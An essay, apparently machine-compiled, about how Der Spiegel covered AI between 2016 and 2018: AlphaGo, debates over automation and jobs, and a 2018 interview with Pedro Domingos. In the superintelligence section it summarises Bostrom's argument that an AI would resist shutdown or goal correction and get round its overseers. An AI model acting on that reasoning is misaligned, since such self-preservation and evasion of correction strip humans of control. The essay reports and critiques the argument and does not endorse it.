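# Der Spiegel's coverage of artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2018

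## The magazine and its reports on AlphaGo

Der Spiegel is a weekly news magazine published in Hamburg. Its first issue came out in January 1947. It covers politics, business, science and culture, and is among the largest magazines of its kind in Europe. Between 2016 and 2018, three stories about artificial intelligence (AI) reached general news readers: the program AlphaGo beat leading human players at the board game Go, economists argued over how many jobs machines would take, and prominent people warned of machines more capable than humans. Der Spiegel put job loss on its cover, and in 2018 it interviewed the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. It is much harder to determine how the magazine covered AlphaGo.

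The name Spiegel covered more than one publication. The publisher started a website in October 1994 to mirror the printed magazine, and from 1995 the site also ran its own stories. The site was called SPIEGEL ONLINE until January 2020, and the publisher combined it with the magazine editorially only in 2019. An article on SPIEGEL ONLINE in 2016 therefore does not show what the printed issue carried that week. The English edition, which dates from 2004, publishes translations, so an English text normally has a German original. The magazine's archive holds the printed issues back to the first year.

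The printed magazine sold about 724,000 copies a week in 2022 and has since slipped below 700,000. In issue 7/2016, from mid-February, Der Spiegel had already printed a letter from a Berlin reader who pointed to "dramatically falling" numbers of readers and subscribers. The same issue opens with a note from the editors about anger and distrust towards the German media, which they describe as new. One reader had put the magazine among the *Lügenpresse*, the "lying press". The quarrel was over refugees and the right-wing party AfD, not science. On its last editorial page, the magazine reprinted what foreign and German papers had lately written about it, including a line from the French daily Le Figaro calling it very serious. The editors chose those quotations, but they show that other newspapers read and cited the magazine.

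### How AlphaGo works

AlphaGo is a product of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data or play instead of writing the rules by hand. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units, joined by connections of different strengths. When the network gives a wrong answer, a mathematical procedure adjusts those strengths slightly. After very many examples the answers become good, without anyone having to specify which features of the input matter.

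The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean a machine that far surpasses people in nearly all intellectual work. No such machine existed in 2016. AlphaGo could play only one board game, so it fell far short of this definition.

The rules of Go are short. Hassabis (2016) explains in *AlphaGo* that players take turns placing black or white stones and try to capture the opponent's stones or surround empty space. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, the Google-owned London company that built the program. A Go board has 19 by 19 points, and a player typically has some 250 legal moves in a game that may last 150 moves. No computer can examine every continuation, because there are roughly 250 to the power of 150 of them. Chess programs get round a similar problem by looking some moves ahead and scoring the resulting position with a formula, but nobody had managed to write a good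 formula for Go.

DeepMind attacked the problem with two networks:

- The policy network looks at a position and proposes a few promising moves, so that the program can ignore most of the 250.
- The value network looks at a position and estimates who is winning, so that the program need not play each line out to the end.

A method called Monte Carlo tree search combines the networks. It tries out continuations from the current position, spends more effort on those that look good, and selects a move after many thousands of trials. According to Rosen's *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go*, the networks were trained first on the games of human experts and then through millions of games the program played against itself.

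Many Go programs before AlphaGo had used tree search, and some had used neural networks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who was not involved in the work, said in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* that "the main novelty is in how they've combined these different ingredients together."

AlphaGo's strongest version ran on more than 1,200 processors and 176 graphics chips, but raw computing power alone does not explain the result. The program examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

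### The matches, and what they supported

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, at DeepMind's offices in London and won 5 to 0. DeepMind did not announce the result until 27 January 2016, to coincide with a paper in the journal *Nature*. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. The International Go Federation's *Deep Learning Takes Computer Go to the Professional Level* compares this result with another from the same month as Fan's match, when the former German champion Franz-Josef Dickhut beat Zen, one of the established Go programs, by 3 to 1. The comparison shows how large an advance AlphaGo was. But Fan held only the second of nine professional ranks, so the result left open whether AlphaGo could challenge the best players.

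AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and won 4 to 1, losing only the fourth game. News reports, including Rosen's, often called Lee the world champion, which is imprecise. Lee had been the outstanding player of the previous decade, but by early 2016 Ke Jie of China had led one widely used world ranking for more than a year. AlphaGo played Ke in Wuzhen in May 2017 and won all three games, the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin.

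In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules and learned only by playing itself. It surpassed all earlier versions and found strategies unknown to human players, according to Science News' *The newest AlphaGo mastered the game with no human input* (2017). A report that AlphaGo "taught itself Go" is therefore accurate for this version but not for the one that beat Lee, which learned from human games.

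A journalist could report all this as a sporting result, an advance in research, or a sign of machines overtaking people. DeepMind favoured the second reading. In *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) call games a testing ground for flexible algorithms and place Go in a series from noughts and crosses in 1952 through checkers and chess to the Atari video games. Hassabis was less restrained with reporters, and in DW's *AI program beats champion at Go* (2016) he spoke of the "Holy Grail" of AI since Deep Blue. The third reading appears in the subtitle of Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, which refers to "a decisive step on the road to overtaking the natural variety" of intelligence.

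The five games of Go showed only that a program could acquire a kind of judgement that people had thought out of reach for another decade, in a game with fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited opportunity to practise. In March 2016, people could only guess whether the method would work for anything else. It did to some extent. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, and its successor, MuZero, learned these games without being told the rules.

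### Der Spiegel in the weeks after the first announcement

Der Spiegel published three print issues in the two and a half weeks after DeepMind's announcement: 5/2016, 6/2016 and 7/2016. The cover story of 6/2016, "Die Hassprediger" ("The preachers of hate"), was about the rise of the AfD. The cover story of 7/2016 was about the first detection of gravitational waves, the ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory, which physicists had just reported. Copies sold in Switzerland had a different cover, on a Swiss journalist turned politician. The contents page of 7/2016 lists no article on Go or artificial intelligence. Besides the cover story, the science pages covered homeopathy, mimosas, school reform, the detention of a sex offender and the growing height of Germans.

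The contents page is weak evidence about AlphaGo coverage. By mid-February the Fan Hui result was more than two weeks old, and a weekly that had already covered it would have had little reason to return to it before the match in Seoul, so its contents page would look the same as if it had ignored the story. SPIEGEL ONLINE could report the result on the day it was announced. Neither the contents page nor the two covers show whether the magazine or its website treated AlphaGo as a game result, a scientific advance or a threat, which experts they quoted, or whether they explained the two networks correctly.

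The gravitational-wave story is one example of how the magazine announced a research result that it thought important. On the contents page, it correctly reported that researchers had detected the waves for the first time. It added that they could now explore the hidden "99 percent of the universe" and that a new era of astronomy was beginning. The new era was a fair description, since astronomers had gained a new kind of instrument. Exploring the 99 percent was still a hope for the future, because the detectors of 2016 could pick up only collisions between extremely dense objects such as black holes, which are a small part of what telescopes miss. The magazine may have written about AI differently, since this summary was only a few lines meant to draw readers to the article on page 104, and astronomy doesn't make people fear for their jobs.

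## Robots, computers and job loss

In 2016 Der Spiegel ran a cover story headlined "You're fired!" In the subtitle, the magazine announced that computers and robots are taking our jobs and offered to tell readers which occupations would still be safe tomorrow. According to *The computers and robots are here*, a retrospective by the German technology consultancy Xpert.Digital, the editors had collected forecasts from technology experts, economists and social scientists. The forecasters disagreed on many points, but most expected routine work to disappear, and some thought mass layoffs possible.

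The Xpert.Digital page is a weak basis for judging the cover story, because it lists neither the studies behind the story nor the occupations the story called safe, and it also advertises AI products. The headline is firmer evidence. It describes readers as having already lost their jobs, whereas the forecasters had said that this could happen. The subtitle softens the claim by implying that certain occupations will survive.

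### "All will be well, perhaps"

In July 2016, Der Spiegel published a very different article, "Alles wird gut – vielleicht" ("All will be well, perhaps"; issue 29/2016, p. 76). Its author, Markus Dettmer, begins in the tone of the cover, describing a machine as a colleague who has no heart or soul and never gets hungry or tired. He writes that the anxious question of the time is whether such machines will replace people. He then reports on a study for the Federal Labour Ministry that found they mostly will not.

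The Munich institute Economix led the study, which covered 44 sectors and 147 occupations. Its researchers estimated that if Germany digitalised faster, by 2030 it would have about 250,000 more people in work, 4 percent higher real economic output and a fifth less unemployment than if it did not speed up. The 250,000 is a net gain, with 13 sectors adding a million jobs and 27 losing 750,000. The researchers counted the jobs that machines endanger, but also those created when digital technology lowers costs and prices and customers buy more.

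A chart next to the article shows how employment in selected sectors would change between 2014 and 2030 if digitalisation went far:

| Sector | Change in people employed |
|---|---|
| Business services, such as IT and research | +1.4 million |
| Education, health and social work | +628,000 |
| Financial services | −6,000 |
| Trade and transport | −147,000 |
| Agriculture and forestry | −184,000 |
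| Public administration | −427,000 |
| Manufacturing | −620,000 |

These numbers do not fit the totals in the text. In the chart, manufacturing and public administration alone lose over a million jobs, but the text gives 750,000 for all 27 losing sectors combined. Most likely the chart follows employment over time, including the effects of an ageing population, while the 750,000 comes from comparing fast digitalisation with slow. Dettmer does not explain this, and he puts the 427,000 jobs in public administration directly after the 750,000, so a reader would conclude that more than half of all the losses fall on government offices. He also makes a smaller mistake when he writes that Labour Minister Andrea Nahles had commissioned the forecasts five years earlier, since she took office only in December 2013.

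The article is careful on the main point, and the "perhaps" in its title reflects the researchers' warning that the gain would not come by itself. They wanted investment in digital networks, more skilled immigrants and a large training effort, because demand would shift towards graduates and away from people with a vocational qualification, the usual route into skilled work in Germany. Nahles wanted employees to have a legal right to further training, including those whose jobs were not yet at risk.

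In the Economix scenarios the article describes, the danger is too little technology, the opposite of the usual fear. If Germany kept to its existing pace, it would lose more old jobs than it gained new ones. Mechanical engineering, which could gain 150,000 jobs, would instead lose more than 280,000.

The cover and the July article are compatible on gross job losses. Someone whose job disappears is out of work even if another sector is hiring, and 750,000 lost jobs would justify a worried cover story. The two pieces conflict on the net result and on what readers should fear.

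Other business pages in issue 29/2016 were closer to Dettmer's article than to the cover. In an interview about refugees on the facing page, Nahles said that Germany needed skilled workers more than helpers, and that she wanted refugees to train before taking the first job on offer. The magazine then profiled EOS, a Bavarian maker of industrial 3D printers with almost 900 staff. EOS had hired 200 people in 2015 and planned to hire 200 more in 2016, and its founder hoped the technology would bring work back from low-wage countries.

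### Where the 47 percent comes from

The most famous number in this debate comes from the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the computer scientist Michael Osborne. They first presented it in 2013, and many newspapers took it to mean that machines would soon abolish almost half of all jobs. The economist Jens Südekum explains the method and objects to that reading in an essay on digitalisation and work, Südekum (2018), in *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit*. The calculation has four steps:

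1. Frey and Osborne took detailed descriptions of the tasks in 702 occupations.
2. Experts sorted 70 of these occupations by hand. They judged 37 fully automatable, among them insurance clerks, and 33 not automatable at all, among them kindergarten teachers.
3. A statistical model worked out which kinds of task went with which label, and used this to give every occupation a value between 0 and 100 percent.
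4. Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as acutely threatened if its value was above 70 percent.

Südekum writes that 47 percent of all occupations ended up in the threatened group. The figure is actually a share of employment in the United States, so occupations with more workers count for more. It therefore cannot be applied directly to Germany, where people work in a different mix of occupations.

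The estimate depends heavily on choices that could have been made differently. Südekum calls the 70 percent threshold arbitrary, and a higher one would have produced a smaller headline number. The judgements on 70 occupations also determine the values for the other 632. The model rates whole occupations, although most jobs combine tasks that a machine could do with others that it could not. Südekum gives the example of a gardener, who can leave the mowing to a robot and spend the time on design. When other economists looked at the tasks within jobs instead, they put the threatened share at 9 percent.

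The calculation measures automation potential, meaning what existing technology could do, whether or not any employer uses it. Even a perfect version would therefore not forecast layoffs, because employers decide whether to automate based on cost. Frey and Osborne gave cooks a value of 96 percent, and prototype robots can prepare demanding meals without help. Südekum points out that practically no restaurant uses them, and he could see no decline in the number of cooks. He concedes that the robots may get cheaper, but a forecast would then depend on future prices and wages, which Frey and Osborne did not estimate.

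Newspapers usually drop the word "could" from predictions of job loss. *Digitalisierung und Beschäftigung* (2018), a paper from the German free-market think tank Stiftung Marktwirtschaft, cites two alarming headlines from the German press, one that robots and computers "could" replace every fourth worker and another that digitalisation "destroys" 3.4 million jobs.

Dettmer neither cites the 47 percent figure nor names Frey and Osborne. He mentions only that the bleakest predictions amount to a *Kahlschlag*, a clear-cutting of the labour market, and that the Economix researchers did more than count endangered jobs. The main objection to studies like Frey and Osborne's is that they stop at that count. It is unclear whether the cover story used the 47 percent figure, since Xpert.Digital's summary does not mention it.

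### The German press on the future of work

Frey and Osborne were certainly well known in German newsrooms by then. *Die Zukunft der Arbeit als öffentliches Thema* (Arlt, Kempe and Osterberg, 2017) examines 360 articles on the future of work from seven daily and four weekly papers, including Der Spiegel. The articles date from 2014 and 2015, so the sample does not include the 2016 cover story. The Otto Brenner Foundation, which belongs to the metalworkers' union IG Metall, published the study.

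The researchers searched a press database for terms such as "world of work" in combination with "digitalisation" or "robot", and added articles from a trade union's press review. They checked the results by hand and left out short news items. The remaining articles came to about 355,000 words and included 46 interviews and 41 guest articles. The researchers used a computer to count words and find terms that occurred together, then read the articles themselves. Interest in the subject was growing fast, with 97 of the articles from 2014 and 263 from 2015.

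The main worry in these articles was that intelligent machines would make human workers superfluous. Journalists regularly cited Frey and Osborne for the pessimistic case, often alongside criticism of their method, and the usual reassurance was that such fears had not come true in the past. They described risks at greater length and in more detail than opportunities. They agreed that education was the right response.

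The researchers' main complaint is that the press treated digitalisation as something like an avalanche, which people can only adapt to. They found that journalists rarely asked who was developing the technology, in whose interest, or whether companies could decide otherwise. A union foundation has an obvious stake in these questions, but they are fair to ask. Dettmer's article only partly fits the complaint. He writes in one place that digitalisation "will strike" wherever administration is involved, which is the language the researchers object to, but most of the article concerns a choice between faster and slower digitalisation, with a minister who wants a new legal right.

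Little in the study is specific to Der Spiegel, because Arlt and colleagues deliberately analysed the eleven papers as one body of text. They quote the magazine once, from April 2014, on crowdsourcing, in which companies offer a task to many people online and may pay only for the entry they choose. The magazine wrote that only the winners earn money and the others have worked for nothing. Its concern was pay and competition between people, rather than machines taking jobs.

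### An old fear with a long run of covers

Der Spiegel had run a similar cover decades before "You're fired!". In 1978, as Stiftung Marktwirtschaft recalls, the cover showed a robot that steals jobs under the words "Fortschritt macht arbeitslos" ("Progress makes people unemployed"). The magazine had published an article called "Die Revolution der Roboter" ("The revolution of the robots") as early as 1955. Südekum reprints Der Spiegel covers spanning more than fifty years and argues that they all illustrate the same fear.

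In the 1950s people feared early computers, then called "electronic brains", because they seemed to threaten the mind, which until then had set people apart from machines. AlphaGo's victories raised a similar fear. In 1978 people feared computers in offices and bookkeeping. Xpert.Digital judges those warnings exaggerated, since new kinds of work appeared and employment did not collapse.

Even the old anecdotes are still told. In one that was popular in the 1950s and 1960s, a car company manager shows the American union leader Walter Reuther a hall full of automatic machines and asks how he will get them to pay union dues. Reuther asks how the manager will get them to buy cars. A German newspaper retold the story in 2014, prompted by the technology of the time, with an anonymous union leader in Reuther's place.

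The revival of the 2010s extended beyond Germany. The Austrian economist Tichy (2016) lists slogans of the time such as "automation anxiety" and "work without men" alongside the German "Roboter erobern die Arbeitswelt" ("Robots conquer the world of work").

The economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" in the 1930s for job losses that arise when machines take over work faster than new work appears. Südekum traces the idea back to Aristotle, who imagined shuttles that wove by themselves and masters who no longer needed slaves. In the late 16th century, he writes, Elizabeth I turned down the inventor of a knitting machine because it would make beggars of her subjects. He concludes that these prophecies have not yet come true.

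That is a good but limited reason for scepticism. The covers prove that the fear returns, but not that it is wrong each time. Südekum also chose covers that fitted his point, so they can't show how often Der Spiegel took the opposite view, as it did in July 2016. He says himself that nobody should rely on history here, because the pessimists know it too and believe this time is different.

### What happened to German jobs

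The labour researchers Katharina Dengler and Britta Matthes tested whether automation potential predicted job losses in Germany between 2013 and 2016. If it did, employment should have grown more slowly in the occupations with the highest potential. Südekum reports that they found high potential mainly in manufacturing and logistics, and that it had risen since 2013. They found no sign that employment had fared worse in the more threatened occupations.

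An occupation can grow even when it is rated as highly automatable, as happened with mechatronics technicians, who build and maintain machines that combine mechanical and electronic parts. The Futuromat, a German online tool that rates how much of a job robots could do, gave the occupation a score of 100 percent in 2016. But according to *Mensch oder Maschine*, published by iwd, the information service of an employer-funded economic institute, the number of technicians grew by almost a third between 2013 and 2018. In 2018 there were only 19 unemployed mechatronics technicians for every 100 vacancies.

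Three to five years is a short time, however, and the German economy was growing. A firm that needs every worker it can find may put off automating, or automate and keep its staff. Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Nicole Woessner and Südekum studied industrial robots over a longer period, from 1994 to 2014. According to a summary by the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2017), a foundation close to the unions, robots reduced employment in German industry by 275,000 jobs over those twenty years, while services gained the same number. The industrial losses averaged about 14,000 jobs a year and came from factories hiring fewer young workers, not from dismissals.

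In the United States, by contrast, many industrial workers lost their jobs to automation, although German industry used far more robots per employee. The number of robots evidently does not determine how many people lose their jobs.

These results are strong evidence that "You're fired!" did not describe Germany up to 2014. But some people may still have lost out, even though the net loss of jobs was zero. Dismissal statistics don't count a school leaver who couldn't find a place in a car factory in 2010 but would have found one in 1995. The new service jobs may also have gone to other people, in other towns and at different wages. Südekum thinks the real problem is inequality, with stagnating pay in the middle of the wage scale, though he adds that robots had so far depressed wages only slightly.

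### Whether AI is different

The best reply from those alarmed about job loss compares workers to horses. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief pointed out that horses had survived many earlier improvements in farming, but became superfluous once steam engines and tractors could do practically everything people had kept horses for. The American writer Martin Ford applied similar reasoning to robots and AI in the 2010s. He argued that earlier machines replaced particular skills and workers moved on to others, but a machine that can learn may acquire those other skills too.

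Südekum responds by pointing to forces that create work. Between 2014 and 2017 Amazon raised the number of robots in its warehouses from 1,400 to 45,000, yet its workforce tripled because lower prices brought in more orders. He also expects the German labour force to shrink from about 45 million people to under 40 million by 2060, so demand for labour could fall somewhat without raising unemployment.

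The Amazon example works only if customers buy enough extra when prices fall and the additional orders still contain tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines. The first condition held in Amazon's case, and Südekum knows of no evidence that the world's wants are nearly satisfied. The two sides disagree mainly about the second, and a study of industrial robots cannot settle it. A welding robot cannot do accounting, but the language models of the 2020s write text and program code, and companies can use one model in many occupations at once.

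Office work already looked vulnerable in the forecasts of 2016. The Economix researchers expected AI to make much of it automatable, which is why their chart showed such poor prospects for public administration. *Digitalisierung im deutschen Arbeitsmarkt* (Lorenz, 2017), a survey of the German debate, opens with Commerzbank, a large bank partly owned by the state. The bank was cutting 9,600 jobs by 2020, and the cuts fell hardest on clerks whose tasks it could now automate. Südekum was calm about unemployment, but he thought AI could do more damage to wages than robots had.

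German figures since then are mixed. Xpert.Digital cites a study by ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, which credits automation with about 560,000 additional jobs in Germany between 2016 and 2021. It also cites a 2025 ifo Institute survey in which 27 percent of companies expected AI to lead to job losses within five years, and reports that the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills had stayed at 1.5 percent since 2022. Xpert.Digital is careless with numbers (490,000 appears in one place as jobs created and in another as jobs that could be lost), so its figures are best treated as rough. The ZEW figure also ends before companies could use ChatGPT, and the ifo figure records what managers expect, which may turn out as wrong as the forecasts of 1978.

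If AI affects German employment as robots did, companies will begin by not replacing people who retire and by hiring fewer beginners, rather than by laying off workers. The unemployment rate could change little for some years.

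## Warnings about superintelligence and the 2018 interview with Pedro Domingos

The economists who disagreed about jobs assumed that people would keep deciding what machines do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk brought the worry to a much larger public. AlphaGo's victories made it topical again. But when Der Spiegel interviewed Pedro Domingos in April 2018, most of the questions were about a different danger, that autocrats would make better use of AI than democracies.

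### Superintelligence, weapons and rivalry between states

Bostrom's argument does not need a machine that hates people. He holds that intelligence and goals are independent of each other, so a very capable machine could pursue almost any goal, however pointless. In his best-known example, the goal is to make paper clips. The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a machine that keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and controls more energy, material and money. The machine therefore has a reason to seek all of these.
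2. People may want to switch the machine off, correct its goal or use the same material for something else. The machine therefore has a reason to get round them.
3. A machine that far surpasses people at planning, persuading and inventing would probably succeed.

The designers would therefore have to get the goal right before the machine became that capable, and nobody knows how to write down everything people care about. In *Superintelligenz*, the German edition of the book, Bostrom compares our position to that of gorillas, whose future now depends on humans.

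Real software might not chase a single goal so stubbornly, and people might notice and correct it before it pulled so far ahead. Bostrom agreed that present systems are limited, so their limits are not an objection. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014), an interview with his publisher, he described existing AIs as mostly specialised, with superhuman results on narrow tasks such as chess.

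Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, since people evolve slowly and could not keep up with a machine that redesigns itself. He and Musk had read Bostrom's book, according to Worldcrunch, an online magazine that publishes foreign journalism in English. Neither man was an AI researcher, so they brought the argument publicity but no new evidence.

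Musk is hard to report accurately because he warned of several things within a few months. Morris (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* that in July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was the greatest risk facing civilisation. He also called for regulation. The Register's *AI bots will kill us all!* (2017) quotes his complaint that people would not know how to react until they saw "robots going down the street killing people". In September he responded to a remark by the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. SiliconANGLE's *Now, Elon Musk is predicting artificial intelligence will start World War III* (2017) quotes his reply that competition between states for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war, which could happen without superintelligence.

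Between those two statements, in August 2017, Musk and more than a hundred other founders of robotics and AI companies wrote to the United Nations about weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. They warned of a third revolution in warfare and asked governments to find a way to protect people from it. AI researchers had published a similar letter in July 2015, which Hawking and Musk also signed. It called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" and predicted that such weapons would be feasible within years.

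A drone that picks its own targets can be far less intelligent than a person, and much of the danger comes from whoever sends it. Governments could agree to ban such drones, but the ban would not address the risk from superintelligence that Bostrom describes.

Der Spiegel has not always separated AI's present dangers from warnings about superintelligence, according to *Forget the “killing machine”* (2026), a critique from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. The critique describes a February 2026 cover story that presented AI as a potential "killing machine" that speeds up military decisions, coordinates cyberattacks and could one day surpass its creators. The 2018 interview did not mix the two subjects, mainly because it hardly touched on either.

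The interview does not show how the magazine or SPIEGEL ONLINE covered Bostrom, Hawking and Musk in news items, columns or book reviews. Wider studies of the German press cannot fill that gap either. Meinungsmonitor Künstliche Intelligenz's *Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (2022) used a computer to sort 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021 into 25 topics, under headings such as economy, science and politics. As the title indicates, science fiction played little part. But the study combines many newspapers and magazines, and a heading such as science does not distinguish an article that explains Bostrom's reasoning from one that only quotes Hawking.

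### Wahlster's reply

In 2015, Wolfgang Wahlster, then head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, told the German trade paper Computerwoche that it was science fiction to claim AI could break loose and threaten humanity.

His interviewer, Jan-Bernd Meyer, asked why it could not happen. Wahlster replied that machines were already better than people at finding regularities in very large amounts of data, but had hardly any common sense and less everyday intelligence than a preschool child. He added that researchers wanted AI to assist people, not to copy human behaviour with all its weaknesses. When Meyer objected that companies were working on such systems, Wahlster blamed hype. He said popular authors without standing in the field had raised false hopes about neural networks and later about expert systems, and that a similar bubble was now forming around machine learning.

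Wahlster's arguments do not answer Bostrom. The preschool comparison concerns the machines of 2015, and Bostrom's argument already assumes that the makers mean well but choose the wrong goal. The remark about a bubble also looks wrong in hindsight, since AlphaGo, which depended on machine learning, beat its first professional that same year. Wahlster was more convincing about the risks he did accept. Attackers could tamper with an AI system without anyone noticing at once, because the software is so complex. Large programs almost always contain errors, and researchers could prove their absence only in small modules. Criminals and terrorists could misuse the technology.

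### Putin, Xi and the bookshelf

Der Spiegel's *The Power of the Algorithms* (2018) is the English version of the interview with Pedro Domingos in issue 16/2018, dated 14 April. Domingos is a professor of computer science at the University of Washington in Seattle and wrote *The Master Algorithm* (2015), a popular book on machine learning. The magazine had a topical reason to visit him, because viewers had spotted the book on Chinese president Xi Jinping's shelf, alongside Marx and Mao, during his televised new year's speech.

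The interviewer asked about thirty questions, most of them about Putin, Xi, Europe's position and Facebook. Only the last two concern people losing control to machines, and none of the thirty mentions Bostrom, Hawking or Musk. The English page opens with a photograph of a robot head in Hong Kong, above the words "What we are seeing now is just the beginning." Domingos was talking about the Chinese government's use of AI to control its population, but under the photograph the quote seems to be about the rise of robots.

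The interviewer first asked Domingos whether Putin was right that the leader in AI would rule the world. Domingos agreed, "realistically", and said that in 20 years one of the players could have won the race, more likely China than Russia. Asked why that would mean world domination, he answered that AI lowers the cost of knowledge by orders of magnitude and that one good system can do the work of a million people. He said one country might then produce a thousand times more knowledge than another.

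Others made the economic half of this argument at the time. Siegele (2018), in a German foreign-policy journal, reports that the economist Ajay Agrawal expects AI to make prediction cheap, much as electricity made light cheap. Light became about 400 times cheaper after the early 19th century. But cheap knowledge does not automatically give one state power over the others, because rivals can buy, copy or steal it. Domingos did not explain why rivals would fail to do so, and the interviewer changed the subject to the bookshelf.

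Domingos's comparison of the competitors was more balanced than his first answer. He said the United States had a good system for turning publicly funded research into companies, and China had a huge pool of data. Europe had fewer researchers than the United States, but its research was better than China's and its population more diverse. He said he might even prefer European data to Chinese data, which was often more repetitive. But he thought Europe was missing out by using AI less in medical research and traffic management. His literary agent had predicted that the book would sell everywhere except in France and Germany, whose people "don't like these things".

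The interviewer spoke as a European, asking whether "we" were losing out to the autocrats and didn't have good reasons to worry. Domingos conceded that there were dangers. He was most convincing on surveillance, which requires no great advance in AI. He said many of China's leaders trained as engineers and see society as another machine to make behave. When the interviewer pointed out that Soviet leaders had also dreamed of ruling the world, Domingos asked what they could have done with today's algorithms, since computers can monitor everybody. That is a fair reply to anyone who takes comfort from the Soviet collapse, though it does not show that surveillance would have rescued the Soviet economy.

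He added that a soldier in most Western countries may lawfully refuse an order, whereas a computer "just executes". This is as close as the interview comes to the weapons letters. The remark fits badly with Domingos's earlier statement that neural networks are "completely opaque" and that even experts do not know exactly how they work. A commander who can't tell how a system reaches its decisions can't be sure that it will execute what he meant. The interviewer did not connect the two statements.

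### Accuracy, explanations and the goals of algorithms

The sharpest disagreement was over the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which was to apply from the following month. Domingos thought the law put too much weight on explaining algorithms' decisions. He said he would choose a system that diagnosed cancer correctly 90 percent of the time but couldn't explain its diagnoses over one that was right 80 percent of the time and could explain them.

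The interviewer asked why algorithms could not be both accurate and explainable. Domingos replied that the most accurate algorithms were neural networks, which capture more of the world's complexity than a person can follow. A law that allowed only fully explainable algorithms would therefore exclude the best ones.

Domingos's choice of the more accurate system is right if doctors simply do what the machine recommends, because it misdiagnoses 10 out of 100 patients and the system that explains its reasoning misdiagnoses 20. But a doctor who can follow the reasoning may notice some of the mistakes. If doctors catch 11 of the 20 and overrule no correct diagnoses, the explained system reaches 91 percent accuracy. If they catch fewer, or catch 11 but also overrule a correct diagnosis, Domingos's choice is at least as accurate. His example leaves out the doctor's effect, which hospital trials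 would have to measure. It also assumes that the first system would remain 90 percent accurate with new patients. In Computerwoche, Wahlster warns that a system trained for too long on the same data can become worse at handling new cases.

Wahlster took the opposite view from Domingos, also using a medical example. He argued that if IBM's Watson system recommends a dangerous operation, it must be able to justify the recommendation to the doctor, who is liable for the result. He admitted that nobody can retrace in detail how a complex system learned from terabytes of data, and asked only for explanations that make a recommendation plausible. But his general rule, that people should not act on advice whose explanation they do not understand, is too simple. He applied it to a nuclear power station where the computer recommends an emergency shutdown. An operator who followed the rule might leave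 a failing reactor running, which would be a much worse mistake than shutting it down unnecessarily.

The law is milder than Domingos implied. It does not ban opaque algorithms, but it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Domingos also criticised the older principle that organisations may use data only for the purpose for which they collected them. He said that with such a rule we would have no penicillin and no X-rays. However, neither discovery came from personal data. Alexander Fleming found penicillin in a mouldy dish of bacteria, and Wilhelm Röntgen found X-rays while experimenting with an electrical tube. The European law also makes allowances for scientific research that reuses data. The interviewer did not challenge the comparison and asked whether Domingos had explained this to European politicians.

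Domingos thought no law could be detailed enough to keep up with everything algorithms do, so lawmakers should instead regulate the objective function, the quantity an algorithm is set to maximise. Facebook's algorithms maximised the time people spent on the site, which spread false news and polarised users. Domingos said Facebook could keep its commercial goal but should have to add social ones, such as the accuracy of what people read.

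A regulator could check a company's stated goal without understanding every calculation behind it. But an algorithm can maximise only what someone has turned into a number, so somebody would have to score millions of posts for truth and decide how to weigh truth against users' attention. In a democracy, many people would not want the government to do this, and leaving it to Facebook would defeat the purpose of regulating the company. The interviewer asked Domingos how he would regulate Facebook but did not ask who would judge whether posts were true.

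The Facebook example is close to Bostrom's argument, though neither man in the interview remarked on it. An algorithm pursued a crude goal very effectively and caused harm its makers had not intended. The main difference is that Facebook can change its algorithm's goal at any time, whereas the machine Bostrom describes would have a reason to prevent such a change.

The interviewer pressed Domingos hardest on Facebook. A month earlier, newspapers had revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users for political advertising. The interviewer asked whether this was the "blow-up" that Domingos had predicted in his book, and whether social media could endanger democracy. Domingos called Facebook reckless about privacy but thought it "a little bit far out" that AI could already sway elections. He reasoned that Facebook earns about $50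 a year from a user who spends perhaps $50,000, and so influences only 0.1 percent of what that person does.

The 0.1 percent figure is calculated correctly, but it cannot rule out that Cambridge Analytica changed the result of the 2016 election. Facebook's income measures what advertisers pay, which may be more or less than the effect of the advertisements. An effect on spending may also differ from an effect on voting, and small effects can decide a close election. Donald Trump won the presidency through three states where his combined lead was under 80,000 votes. None of this shows that Cambridge Analytica did change the result. Domingos did expect the danger to grow as the technology improved.

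### Who controls the machines

Near the end, the interviewer asked Domingos to explain the book's line that any sufficiently advanced AI is "indistinguishable from God". Domingos said that people constantly fear a revolt of the machines, but that this "is not going to happen". He said people could instead hand over control voluntarily, because the machines seem objective, have more data and lack human failings. He cited history as evidence of how willing people are to obey leaders and gods, and said they are psychologically prepared to leave things to AI although they should not.

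Domingos gave no reason in the interview for ruling out a revolt, and the interviewer did not ask for one. Three years earlier, his university department had summarised his view that machines lack common sense and an all-purpose intelligence, and that they stay within their programming and the goals people set for them (UW CSE, 2015). A few months after the interview, he repeated his conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them* (Domingos, 2018). Bostrom also assumes a machine that pursues a goal people gave it, but in his argument the danger arises because the goal is a bad one.

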